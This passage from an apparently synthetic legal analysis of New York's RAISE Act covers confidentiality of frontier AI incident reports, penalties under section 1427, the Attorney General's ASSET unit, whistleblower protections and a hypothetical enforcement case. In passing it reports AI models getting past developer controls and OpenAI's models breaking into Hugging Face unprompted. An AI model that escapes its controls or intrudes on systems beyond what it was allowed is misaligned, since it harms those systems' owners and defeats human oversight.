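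The argument would probably fail. A court could read the reference as describing the assessments rather than the report, because developers assess internal risks under the frameworks that section 1421 requires. It could also correct the reference as an obvious drafting error, because section 1422 elsewhere requires DIGIT to let companies submit the summaries confidentially and to limit access to authorized staff. Even if the argument succeeded, the Freedom of Information Law's ordinary exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, would protect much of the content. Still, a one-word amendment would remove the doubt, and companies might then write more freely.

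Disclosure statements are different, because section 1422(6) does not mention them. The duty to publish a list of registered developers excludes only the contact details of the people named in the statement. Someone who asked DIGIT for a private lab's list of 5% owners would therefore have a reasonable case for getting it, although the agency could still rely on the ordinary exceptions.

The exemption only allows DIGIT to refuse a records request. It does not stop a developer from publishing its own report, and it does not by itself prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over a copy in a lawsuit.

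### Sharing reports with other governments

DIGIT may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. The section suggests that DIGIT weigh the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate, and allows it to consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and a developer's cybersecurity. Reports remain exempt from New York's public-records law when DIGIT shares them.

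Section 1422 specifically names the Attorney General, who can sue large developers, but says only that DIGIT "shall consider" sending her office reports and summaries, as appropriate. DIGIT could consider every report and send none, and it does not have to record its reasons. The Attorney General therefore depends on another agency for evidence that she would have received directly under the June 2025 text. The two offices have good reason to cooperate, and a written agreement to forward every incident report would solve most of the problem.

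The power to share extends to bodies outside New York. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have, and argues that New York could do this without new legislation. DFS would have an advantage here because it is a financial regulator. The same few companies will file in several states, so officials who compared reports could notice that two developers had similar incidents, or that one company had described the same event differently in New York and California.

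The proposal could also expose the reports. New York's exemption applies only to its own records law, and the receiving state's law would govern the copy it held. If that law had no matching exemption, a resident there might obtain a report that a New Yorker could not. Each additional recipient also gives hackers another place to look for accounts of how a model got past its developer's controls. DIGIT should check a state's records law and security before sending it anything, and start with states that have similar legislation.

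### Secrecy and public knowledge

The strongest reason to keep incident reports confidential is that developers file them within days, often before fixing the weakness involved, so a public report might teach others how to exploit it. Early reports also contain errors, and a company that expected news coverage soon after filing would have reason to write as little as possible or to persuade itself that no incident had occurred.

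Those reasons weaken over time, but the confidentiality has no end date. The only regular account of incidents will be a yearly report from DIGIT, starting on January 1, 2028. It must include anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any changes it recommends to the act. An incident in January 2027 might therefore not appear in any official document for a year. Section 1422 requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two committees. It does not expressly require publication, although WRFA described the report as public after Hochul's September announcement.

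DIGIT will find it difficult to keep developers anonymous because only a handful of companies are large enough to register. If it wrote that one developer's agents had broken into a company that hosts AI models, most people in the industry could name the developer. To prevent that, DIGIT might have to write only "one incident involving loss of control," and readers would learn almost nothing.

Secrecy also weakens oversight. Watchdog groups like the one that challenged OpenAI in California need documents they can compare, and nobody outside the government will be able to compare these filings. The public will find it hard to judge DIGIT, too. If the office received ten alarming reports and acted on none, outsiders might never learn of it unless an employee or a legislator told them.

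DIGIT can reduce this drawback without new legislation, because section 1429 mentions publication requirements and information from after an incident. DIGIT could require developers to publish an account of each incident once they have fixed the weakness, or after six months at the latest. Developers would have the same right to redact these accounts as they have for their other public documents. They would keep their protection while the danger lasted, and a hospital or bank deciding whether to rely on a model could find out what had gone wrong with it.

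## Violations, penalties and who can be sued

Section 1427 lets the New York Attorney General sue a large frontier developer for a money penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time a company breaks the act and $3 million for each later violation. DIGIT can separately impose much smaller fines on companies that fail to register. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, and section 1427 does not apply to frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

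### The four grounds for a lawsuit

Under the official text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the Attorney General can sue when a large frontier developer:

1. fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires;
2. makes a false or misleading statement that section 1421 forbids;
3. fails to report an incident as section 1422 requires;
4. fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

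The required documents include the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Each document must be "compliant," so a company risks a penalty for leaving two of the ten required topics out of its framework, as well as for publishing no framework. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also counts the disclosure statement as a required document. Section 1428 tells a company to "file" the statement, and filing a document with an office is transmitting it in the ordinary sense, though a company could object that the section doesn't say "transmit."

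A late incident report probably counts as a failure to report, since section 1422 sets the deadline. Failing to warn the police or another authority within 24 hours probably counts too, although section 1422 uses "disclose" rather than "report" for that duty.

The list omits some duties. A company must keep the unredacted text of its published documents for five years, but destroying that text after one year would not be a failure to publish, transmit or report anything. The list also omits the yearly review of the framework. However, the framework must describe how the company revises it, so a company that skipped the review would usually have broken its own framework.

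The list also limits what DIGIT can achieve by making rules. If DIGIT required developers to send a follow-up account of each incident, a large developer that sent nothing would arguably have failed to transmit a document required "under this article." But a rule requiring something other than a document or a report might carry no penalty.

### Maximum amounts and the measure of severity

The dollar figures in section 1427 are maximums. The penalty for a first violation is capped at $1 million, so a court could set it at $20,000. The Attorney General has to win any penalty in court. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* incorrectly describes penalties "starting at $1 million" and says DFS imposes them.

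The amount of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation," but the act lists no factors for judging severity. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes the measure as severity of harm, which is not quite the same. A company that is two hours late reporting an incident that killed 60 people may have committed a minor violation, while a company that hides a harmless incident for a year may have committed a serious one. A court would probably also consider whether the company acted deliberately and how much danger it created. Section 1427 does not mention the company's size or what it gained, so a judge would have little basis in the text for imposing a larger penalty on a richer company.

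The RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so four violations could cost a company up to $10 million. California caps every violation at $1 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's cap is therefore higher only from the second violation on.

### Counting violations

Section 1427 does not specify how to count violations when a failure continues. If a large developer publishes its framework 100 days late, that could count as one violation or 100.

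Other New York statutes suggest that a continuing failure counts as one violation. *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 645*, in the same code as the RAISE Act, makes each day a separate violation. Another statute published by the New York State Senate adds up to $500 for each day a repeat violation continues. The RAISE Act itself has a daily penalty for late registration. The legislature evidently knew how to penalize each day of a violation but did not do so in section 1427. The state could reply that the duty to have a published framework applies every day, so each day without one is a new violation. That argument is weaker because courts usually read penalty laws narrowly.

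Violations involving separate documents or statements are easier to count. A company that releases three models without transparency reports has failed to publish three documents. A company that sends no internal-use summaries for two years has probably missed eight, and those eight violations could cost it $22 million.

It is also unclear whether a "subsequent" violation must follow a court judgment on an earlier one. If it only has to happen later, the Attorney General can seek the higher amount for every violation after the first, even in her first lawsuit. If it must follow a judgment, the penalty for each violation before the first judgment is capped at $1 million.

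| Facts, in a single first lawsuit | "Subsequent" means later in time | "Subsequent" means after a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate violations | $10 million | $4 million |
| Framework 100 days late, counted as one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Framework 100 days late, counted by the day | $298 million | $100 million |

The wording favors the Attorney General because section 1427 refers to a subsequent violation without mentioning a judgment. A developer would argue that higher penalties for repeat offenders are meant for companies that ignored a warning, and that a company has had no warning until a court rules against it. Section 1427 also sets no period after which the count of violations starts again. By contrast, the higher penalties under *N.Y. Envtl. Conserv. Law § 71-2730* apply to second and later violations in the same calendar year. Without such a limit, a minor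 violation in 2035 could carry a penalty of up to $3 million because of another minor violation in 2027.

### Whether a court can order a company to change its conduct

Section 1427 no longer mentions injunctions, which the June 2025 text allowed, or declaratory relief, a formal ruling on what the law requires. Section 645, by contrast, expressly allows injunctions. Because the legislature removed these words from section 1427, a court would probably conclude that the section does not authorize such orders.

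Some guides still list injunctive relief. Gluck's chart from January 2026 includes it under section 1427, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the Attorney General can seek it.

If a company's framework has no usable section on internal risks and the company refuses to write one, the Attorney General can seek a penalty under section 1427 but probably cannot get an order to fix the document. Paying the penalty does not end the company's duty, so she could sue again over the same gap, this time for up to $3 million. Section 1424 preserves remedies under existing law, and she may be able to get an order through her powers under other statutes.

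### The gap for smaller developers

Smaller frontier developers have duties under the act, but all four grounds in section 1427 require the violator to be a large frontier developer.

A lab with $400 million in revenue could train a frontier model, lose control of it, learn that it had injured someone and never tell the state. The lab would have broken section 1422, but the Attorney General could not recover a penalty under section 1427. DIGIT could not easily create a penalty by rule, because an agency generally needs the legislature's permission to do so.

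Suppose the lab's revenue passes the threshold in 2027, so it becomes a large developer in January 2028. The state still could not penalize it for a false statement it made in 2027, because it was not a large developer at the time. It is less clear whether the state could penalize it for the unreported injury. The state could argue that the lab is still failing to report in 2028, and the lab could answer that the failure was complete once the 72 hours had passed.

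The gap comes from California's SB 53, whose text New York borrowed. Gluck's chart shows that California's Attorney General can likewise sue only large frontier developers under that law. If legislators wanted to spare young companies a ruinous fine, they could have set a lower maximum fine instead of removing the penalty altogether. Under the act, a smaller developer's main legal reason to comply is the risk of a lawsuit under some other law.

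### Private lawsuits and blaming someone else

Section 1427 rules out a private right of action, which would let individuals or companies sue over violations of the Act. For example, a hospital whose systems a model has damaged cannot sue the developer for missing the 72-hour deadline.

The hospital can still sue for negligence, and it might cite the missed deadline as proof that the developer was careless. New York courts sometimes treat the violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself, but the developer would object that doing so here would indirectly allow the private lawsuit that the act excludes. The hospital would have a better chance if it offered the violation as one piece of evidence among others.

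Section 1427 also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. This clause only prevents the act from being read as removing that argument, so it does not give developers a complete defense. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that California's law has no such clause.

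The clause will rarely help against the penalties in section 1427, because the four grounds concern documents, statements, reports and promises, not harm. If criminals steal a model and use it to kill someone, the developer can blame them for the death but not for its own failure to report the incident. The argument could matter more in a negligence case, where the plaintiff has to prove who caused the harm. "Factor" is broad enough that a developer might even try to blame its model's unexpected behavior, but that would be a poor defense because the developer's framework is supposed to describe how it manages such behavior.

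### DIGIT's penalties for registration failures

DIGIT can impose some penalties without going to court, after giving the company notice and holding a hearing. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the penalty at $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. A company that files 90 days late would owe up to $90,000.

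DIGIT can also collect an amount equal to any oversight fee the company owes. This amount could be the fee itself or an added penalty of the same size, so a company with an unpaid $2 million fee could owe either $2 million or $4 million in total. The first reading is more natural because the section covers "fees, and costs" as well as penalties. On that reading, a company that files its statement but pays its fee late owes nothing extra under this provision.

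These penalties are "in addition to" any others under the act. If Wiley Rein is right that the disclosure statement is a required document under section 1427, the Attorney General could also sue over the same late filing. The company that filed 90 days late could then owe up to $1.09 million in total.

The penalty applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model," a term the act never defines. The term presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, because only those developers have to register.

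### Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but a much smaller share for the leading labs. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). At that rate, its annual revenue would be $32.6 billion, and a $1 million penalty would be about 0.003% of it. A penalty of 0.2% would be about $65 million.

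The argument that such penalties cannot deter has four premises:

1. A company will break a duty if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay.
2. It expects to pay the likely penalty multiplied by the chance that the state finds out, sues and wins.
3. For a leading lab, breaking some duties is worth more than that.
4. A court cannot exceed the ceilings, however much the company gained.

If all four are true, a leading lab will break those duties whenever it is profitable.

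Suppose a lab's framework promises a week of outside testing before each release, and the lab skips it to launch a week early. At Anthropic's average for the first half of 2026, a week's revenue is about $630 million. If the new model adds 1% to that, launching early brings in an extra $6.3 million. If the lab thinks it has an even chance of escaping a penalty, it expects to pay at most $500,000 for a first violation. The extra revenue is far larger than the expected penalty, though some of it would go on costs.

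Legislators could instead tie penalties to a violator's profit or computing costs. *Section 5-119 Violations; sanctions*, part of New York's Energy Law, allows up to $1,000 per offense or three times the profit from the violation, whichever is greater. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, those maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. Restoring New York's 2025 figures would have less effect, since $30 million is about eight hours of Anthropic's revenue.

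The third premise is true of only some duties. Registering a company or adding a few facts to a system card costs much less than $1 million, so even a modest chance of a penalty gives a company reason to do it. The argument is most convincing for the duties that matter most for safety, which are those that delay a profitable launch or force a company to admit something embarrassing.

Defenders of the act can also reply that a violation may lose a company business on top of the penalty, because banks, hospitals and governments may hesitate to buy from a company that a court has found to have lied about safety. The evidence is mixed. The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 did not prevent the releases it disputed later that year, but no court had upheld the accusation, so this shows the effect of bad publicity and not of a judgment. Bad publicity also does less damage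 if customers think every supplier is the same. OpenAI answered California's lawsuit in November by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

Penalties for separate violations can also add up. In the example of the skipped test, the lab has broken its framework. It may commit two more violations if its transparency report omits required information about the testing and an executive then announces that the company followed its framework. The combined maximum penalty for all three would be $7 million. The expected penalty would exceed the $6.3 million the early launch brought in only if the lab were nearly certain to be caught and the court awarded close to the maximum. A judge might also treat the three violations as a single act of misconduct and set a low penalty for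 each.

Other lawsuits are a more serious deterrent. A published framework records the precautions a company thought necessary, and proof that the company ignored them would help anyone suing over the resulting harm. The California Attorney General already uses this kind of argument in the lawsuit against OpenAI. Barmann reports that the suit seeks monetary damages and an order to stop the risky activities, and section 1427 mentions neither. Florida's attorney general filed a similar suit in June, and OpenAI faces others over delusions and suicides linked to ChatGPT. Franzen reports that Anthropic has warned investors of liabilities its insurance may not cover, though companies selling shares routinely list such risks.

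This deterrent also gives companies reason to promise less in their frameworks and write shorter incident reports, so that less can be used against them. It depends on someone being able to sue under another law. If a skipped test causes no harm, there may be no such case, and the company may face only the penalty in section 1427.

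## The Attorney General's ASSET unit and how it can bring a case

On November 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit can't sue under the act until it takes effect in January 2027, so any account of how the unit will work is a prediction.

### What James announced

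ASSET's job is to enforce AI laws, give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the Attorney General's office, and develop policy proposals. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists the unit's subjects as consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, so frontier models will be only part of its work. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel for the Economic Justice Division, which handles consumer fraud. The unit will be part of that division and work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), from the news site FingerLakes1.

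The unit will also help enforce several other laws. One requires reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts among chatbot users, and another requires disclosure that a chatbot is not human. A newly signed law on unsafe chatbot features for children takes effect in June 2027. Others prohibit the harmful distribution of intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and require advertisers to disclose when they use AI in place of human performers.

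News reports of the announcement give no budget or headcount and mention no engineers or AI researchers on the staff. EconoTimes described Phillips as the unit's "incoming leader" and said hiring was under way.

The RAISE Act authorizes the Attorney General to sue and does not mention ASSET. The unit therefore has no legal powers of its own, and a future Attorney General could merge or close it without a change in the law. A developer also could not get a case dismissed on the ground that lawyers from another bureau had brought it.

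### How the unit can learn of a violation

The easiest evidence to collect is on the developers' own websites. Staff can check on January 1 whether each large developer has published a framework that covers the ten required matters. They can then compare each new transparency report with the framework, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's documents in California. These checks work well for finding missing or incomplete documents, but poorly for detecting skipped tests that a company describes vaguely, and they can't reveal unreported incidents.

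DIGIT will hold the confidential filings, but it only has to consider passing them on. The Attorney General has one way to compel it to share them, which is an inquiry under section 63(8) of the Executive Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *General duties*. She can open an inquiry into a matter of public safety if the governor approves, and public officers must then give her the information she requests. This would be a clumsy way to obtain a routine incident report, and a standing agreement between the two offices would be much easier.

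Company insiders are the most likely source of information about hidden violations. On September 17, 2026, James's office urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through its online whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. Clark (2026) called this "actively soliciting" complaints in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*, published in Capitol Confidential, a newsletter on state government. The alert invited reports from any worker with relevant inside knowledge and named no company or investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), from FingerLakes1. It also said that James's office had helped draft the RAISE Act, so some of her lawyers should know the text well.

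An anonymous tip is safer for the worker but less useful to the state, because the unit can't call an unknown person as a witness and may be unable to ask them what a document means. An anonymous worker can partly make up for this by saying exactly which records exist and who keeps them, so that the unit knows what to demand.

Journalists and outside researchers can supply leads that no insider has offered, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Consumers can also complain to the Attorney General's office, but they can seldom tell whether a lab followed its framework.

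### Which law protects workers who report

The final RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The law firm Cooley says the March 2026 amendment removed the employee protections, but they were already gone before the June 2025 vote. The Labor Law's wording largely supports Bores's view that it covers most of the same conduct, at least for people who work in New York.

Section 740 of the Labor Law forbids an employer to fire, demote, threaten or otherwise punish a worker for disclosing certain conduct to a supervisor or a public body. Both the Attorney General's office and DIGIT are public bodies. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* gives the two kinds of conduct a worker can report:

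- something the worker reasonably believes violates a law, rule or regulation;
- something the worker reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety."

The worker can be wrong, so long as the belief was reasonable. From January, a developer that breaks its framework will violate a statute, so an engineer who reports a skipped test will have a strong claim to protection. An engineer at a smaller developer who reports a concealed safety incident should have one too, because the duty to report incidents is law even where the state can't recover a penalty. For conduct before January, the worker would have to rely on another law or on the danger to the public.

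A worker who reports to a public body, including through the portal, must normally have first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and given the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The exceptions include an imminent and serious public danger, and a reasonable belief that the company would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. A worker who reports anonymously without telling a supervisor could lose this protection if the employer later identifies them, unless an exception applies.

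A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order the company to give the worker the job back and to pay lost wages, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It can add punitive damages if the violation was willful, malicious or wanton. The company is not liable if it acted for another reason, such as poor performance, and the two sides often dispute the reason. The court can also make the worker pay the company's legal fees if the claim had no basis.

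Section 740 protects disclosures to supervisors and public bodies, so an engineer at an AI company who goes only to a newspaper or an outside research group can't rely on it. It covers former employees and individual contractors, but the conduct they report must be their employer's. If a testing firm fires an employee for reporting that an AI lab hid a bad result, the firm could argue that section 740 doesn't apply because the misconduct was the lab's.

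A bigger problem is that many of the largest AI companies are in California, and a New York court might not apply New York's employment law to someone who works in San Francisco. That person would probably depend on California's SB 53, which expressly protects certain AI whistleblowers. It also requires some companies to set up anonymous reporting channels and forbids covered companies from using restrictive confidentiality agreements to silence workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. It is less certain whether SB 53 would protect a Californian who reports a breach of New York's act to New York's Attorney General.

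A federal law could close these gaps, and one bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is before Congress. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the bill could leave out both outside evaluators hired to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

### Powers outside the RAISE Act

Section 1427 of the RAISE Act lets the Attorney General sue for a penalty, but it does not cover how she may investigate before she sues. To investigate, she has to use older laws, which also allow remedies that section 1427 does not list.

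| | RAISE Act, section 1427 | Executive Law, section 63(12) | General Business Law, section 349 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be sued | Large frontier developers | Any person or company in business | Any person or company doing business in New York |
| What the state must show | One of four listed violations | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality | A deceptive, unfair or abusive practice |
| What a court can order | A civil penalty | An end to the conduct, restitution and damages | An end to the conduct and restitution |
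| Subpoenas before a lawsuit | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |

New York courts have long given the Attorney General considerable freedom to issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. A 1978 decision reproduced by Leagle refers to the office's "broad authority to conduct investigations" into illegal business practices, whether or not anyone has complained. A company can still ask a court to cancel a subpoena, and courts generally do so when the demand has no factual basis or the documents aren't reasonably related to the inquiry.

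Section 63(12) is broad. "Illegality" can mean a breach of almost any law, and fraud includes concealment and false promises. New York courts have generally not required proof that the company meant to deceive anyone. The main limit is that the conduct must be repeated or persistent, but conduct that affects more than one person counts as repeated, and continuing a single illegal act counts as persistent. Leaving a framework incomplete for three months after a warning would seem to qualify.

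The September alert listed the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits hacking, among the laws whose violation the office could pursue. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore lead to a case in New York even if the RAISE Act didn't require the developer to report it. The state would struggle to prove intent, though, because the federal law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and OpenAI's models broke in without anyone telling them to. The alert also cited New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, but that law protects people's private information, so it would not cover stolen model weights.

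Section 349 has prohibited deceptive business practices for decades, and the FAIR Business Practices Act extended it to unfair and abusive ones. Governor Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and it took effect on February 17, 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Only the Attorney General can sue over unfair or abusive conduct, while private lawsuits remain limited to deception, according to Orrick (2026), another law firm. Under the act, the Attorney General also no longer has to show that a practice was aimed at consumers, as courts had required, so she can now sue over a lab's misleading statements to a bank or a hospital that buys its model.

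Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349*, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This comes close to the ban on unreasonably risky releases that the legislature took out of the RAISE Act. Suppose a lab sold a model that its own tests had shown would readily help strangers break into home computers. The state could call the sale unfair without mentioning the RAISE Act. The argument is much weaker for a rare catastrophe, because New York's definition borrows the federal meaning of "substantial injury," which usually excludes speculative harm, and a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster is hard to describe as "likely."

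Before suing under Section 349, the Attorney General must usually give the company five business days to explain in writing why she shouldn't. The company also has a complete defense if the practice is subject to federal rules and complies with them, which could become important if a federal agency writes rules for frontier models.

### Whether these powers reach smaller developers

Neither section 63(12) nor section 349 has a revenue threshold, so they might partly fill the gap that section 1427 leaves for smaller developers.

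The easier cases involve deception. If a lab with $80 million in revenue tells business customers that outside experts have tested its model for biological risks when none have, the state can sue under section 349, as it could sue any other company, without using the RAISE Act. A lab that makes no public statements and has no customers is harder to sue under that section, because it may not be conducting any trade in New York.

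It is less clear whether the state can use section 63(12) against a smaller developer that breaks the RAISE Act itself, for instance by hiding two critical safety incidents. The state would argue that the incident-reporting duty covers every frontier developer, that breaking it twice is repeated illegality, and that section 63(12) applies to any illegality.

The developer could reasonably reply that the legislature limited lawsuits under the RAISE Act to large companies, and that the state would be getting around that limit. The RAISE Act also has no clause connecting it to these older powers, though the legislature has written one into another law. Another article of the General Business Law, published by the New York State Senate, makes any violation unlawful under section 349 and treats repeated violations as persistent illegality under section 63(12).

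The state's argument is probably stronger. Section 1424 of the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), provides that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law," and section 63(12) is existing law. The state's reading would also preserve most of the effect of the legislature's choice, because a small lab would still not face penalties of $1 million or more, only an order to file its reports and compensate anyone it had harmed. However, no court has ruled on the question, and an order to report an old incident is a mild consequence for having hidden it.

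Large developers could also object that the state can't use section 63(12) to obtain the injunctions the legislature dropped from the RAISE Act. The same answer applies, though it is a little weaker here because the legislature deliberately deleted the injunction language.

### An invented case

Suppose a lab earned $3 billion in 2026 and has trained a frontier model that it sells in New York. Its framework says that before releasing any model with notable biological abilities, the lab "will" have an independent laboratory study whether the model helps novices grow dangerous viruses. The independent laboratory studies an early version in January 2027. The lab then trains the model for two more months, which makes it much better at biology, and books a second study that will take five weeks.

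On March 3, managers cancel the second study because a competitor is about to launch. Staff run their own two-day test instead. The lab releases the model on March 15 and writes in its transparency report that independent experts "tested the model for biological risks, in line with our framework."

An engineer in the lab's Manhattan office tells her manager that the release broke the framework. He answers that the decision is final. On March 22 she sends the cancellation message and the name of the independent laboratory through the Attorney General's portal. She has told a supervisor and reasonably believes that he won't correct the problem, so section 740 should protect her. Without her tip, the unit might never have examined this release closely, because the sentence in the transparency report seems ordinary.

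Staff first save dated copies of the framework and the transparency report, since the lab could change its website at any time. They also confirm that the act applies. By registering with DIGIT as a large frontier developer, the lab has come close to admitting its revenue and status. The state must still show that this model meets the compute threshold and is connected to New York, but a lab that has published a framework and a report for the model will find it awkward to deny either.

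Then they read the promise. The word "will" commits the lab to seeking an outside study. If the framework had used "may" instead, or added "where appropriate," the case would probably end here.

The unit relies on sections 63(12) and 349 to subpoena the developer's contract with the independent laboratory, the results of both tests, messages about the launch date, and the unredacted text of the transparency report. The developer might object that one cancelled study is not the repeated or persistent conduct that section 63(12) requires. The unit can answer that an investigation is meant to find out whether there were others, and that section 349 has no such requirement for a misleading statement. The engineer's message gives the subpoena a factual basis, so a court would probably uphold it. The developer could still hand over very little, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

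**The offer to settle.** Before suing, the Attorney General can accept an "assurance of discontinuance," a written promise to stop a practice. Here the lab might agree to complete the outside study within six weeks, to commission one for every later release, and to pay for the investigation. If it broke that promise, the breach alone would be enough to prove a violation unless the lab rebutted it. The state would get a change in the lab's conduct, which section 1427 doesn't offer. The state generally couldn't make the lab pay into a fund for AI safety research, because section 63(16) bars most settlement terms that let the state, the company or anyone else decide how the money is spent.

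If the lab refuses, the state sues in Supreme Court, New York's main trial court, and makes two claims under section 1427.

| What the state must prove | Main evidence | The lab's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1: the framework required an outside study of this model | The copy saved in March | The January study was enough |
| Claim 1: no such study took place | The contract, the cancellation message, the engineer's testimony | The early version was essentially the same model |
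| Claim 2: the statement about independent experts was misleading | The report and the dates of the tests | It was literally true |
| Claim 2: the statement was material | Evidence from customers or safety experts | Readers cared about the result, not about who ran the test |

The first claim is simpler because the state doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous, that anyone was harmed or that the lab meant to break its promise. The dispute will be over whether the January study counts, and the lab's records may settle it. If they show that scores on biology tests rose from 40% to 70% after the extra training, the lab will struggle to argue that the independent laboratory studied the same model.

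The exception for statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith is relevant to the second claim. The lab would probably have to prove that it qualifies, since a party relying on an exception normally must. If the sentence's writer didn't know about the cancellation, that might show good faith, but it would not clearly make the statement reasonable for a company whose managers had cancelled the study twelve days earlier.

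During the lawsuit, the lab may want records of what it told DIGIT or what DIGIT said about the lab's filings. Section 63(18) prevents the lab from demanding DIGIT's records through the Attorney General, so it would have to seek them from DIGIT.

If the state wins both claims, the court sets penalties according to severity. The maximum is $4 million, or $2 million if a violation counts as "subsequent" only after an earlier judgment. The state may also ask for an order under section 63(12) requiring the outside study. The lab would reply that a single launch isn't repeated illegality, but that argument would fail if the state had learned through its subpoena that the lab also cancelled the study for two earlier models.

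The weakness of this process is that it is slow. California sued OpenAI just seven weeks after serving a subpoena in September 2026, but that case has only begun. In the hypothetical case, a fight over the subpoena and then a trial could easily last into 2028. By then the lab would probably have replaced the model, and people would be learning from the study about a product few of them still used.

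### The Cameo settlement

James's office has experience with technology companies that mislead the public, but one of its smaller cases shows how different a RAISE Act case would be from the usual kind. Cameo, which sells personalized celebrity videos, failed to make sure viewers knew that some of its videos were paid endorsements. New York joined a 30-state settlement under which Cameo paid $100,000, including $25,000 to New York, and agreed to set up programs to correct the problem, according to Legal Newsline's *New York Attorney General Letitia James*.

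As in the invented case, the company did wrong by letting people believe something untrue. The settlement also required a change in practice, which probably mattered more than the money. But anyone could see that a Cameo video had no label, whereas the evidence of a skipped safety test is inside the lab. Thirty states could also share the work because consumer law covers deceptive advertising in every state, while few states have a law like the RAISE Act. A settlement of this size doesn't show much about how the office would fare against a company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on its defense.

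### Whether the unit will have enough people

A November 2026 survey by the association of state chief information officers gives some reason for doubt. StateScoop reported that at least 46 states have put someone in charge of AI, but 56% of the officials who responded had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey covers people who manage AI within state governments, not those who sue companies over it. It mainly suggests that states find it hard to pay for AI work, but ASSET will be hiring from the same pool of candidates.

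The Attorney General's office has more than 650 assistant attorneys general, according to The Drop Times' *NYS Office of the Attorney General*, so ASSET can borrow lawyers who know how to run a long case. Technical knowledge will be harder to find elsewhere in the office, since ASSET is supposed to supply it to everyone else.

How much of that knowledge a case needs depends on the violation. Most of the invented case depends on a promise, a calendar and a few messages, so a good consumer fraud lawyer could handle it with one expert witness. A case over whether a lab had wrongly placed a model below the lab's own danger threshold would be much harder, because the state would have to challenge the lab's testing methods, perhaps with experts who had never had full access to the model.

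The number of companies is also small. If five large developers register and each releases six new or substantially modified models a year, the unit will have five frameworks and 30 transparency reports to read. Two or three capable people could read them all thoroughly. They could then publish a short note on what was missing, which might lead some developers to correct their frameworks without a lawsuit.

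The more serious risk is that the unit's other work will take priority over the RAISE Act. Complaints about scams, chatbots and intimate images come from people who have already been harmed, and there may be thousands of them, but a paragraph missing from a safety framework has no victim to report it. A small team could leave the RAISE Act documents unread for months unless Phillips assigns someone to them, and nothing public yet shows whether she will.

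## Whether federal action or a constitutional challenge could block enforcement

As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the RAISE Act, and nobody appeared to have sued to block it or California's SB 53, but either could still happen. The Trump administration wants Congress to displace state AI laws and has set up a team of lawyers to challenge them. An AI company is already making a free-speech argument in California that could also apply to New York's law.

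### Preemption and the limits of an executive order

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing that states may not regulate a subject. Courts also find preemption by implication, for example when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. A federal agency's rule can preempt state law only if Congress gave the agency the power to make that rule.

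An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It does not by itself become law for the states, so it cannot cancel a New York statute. Someone still has to win a lawsuit, because the Justice Department's new team cannot displace a state law merely by existing, as the law firm Baker Botts notes.

### What the administration has done

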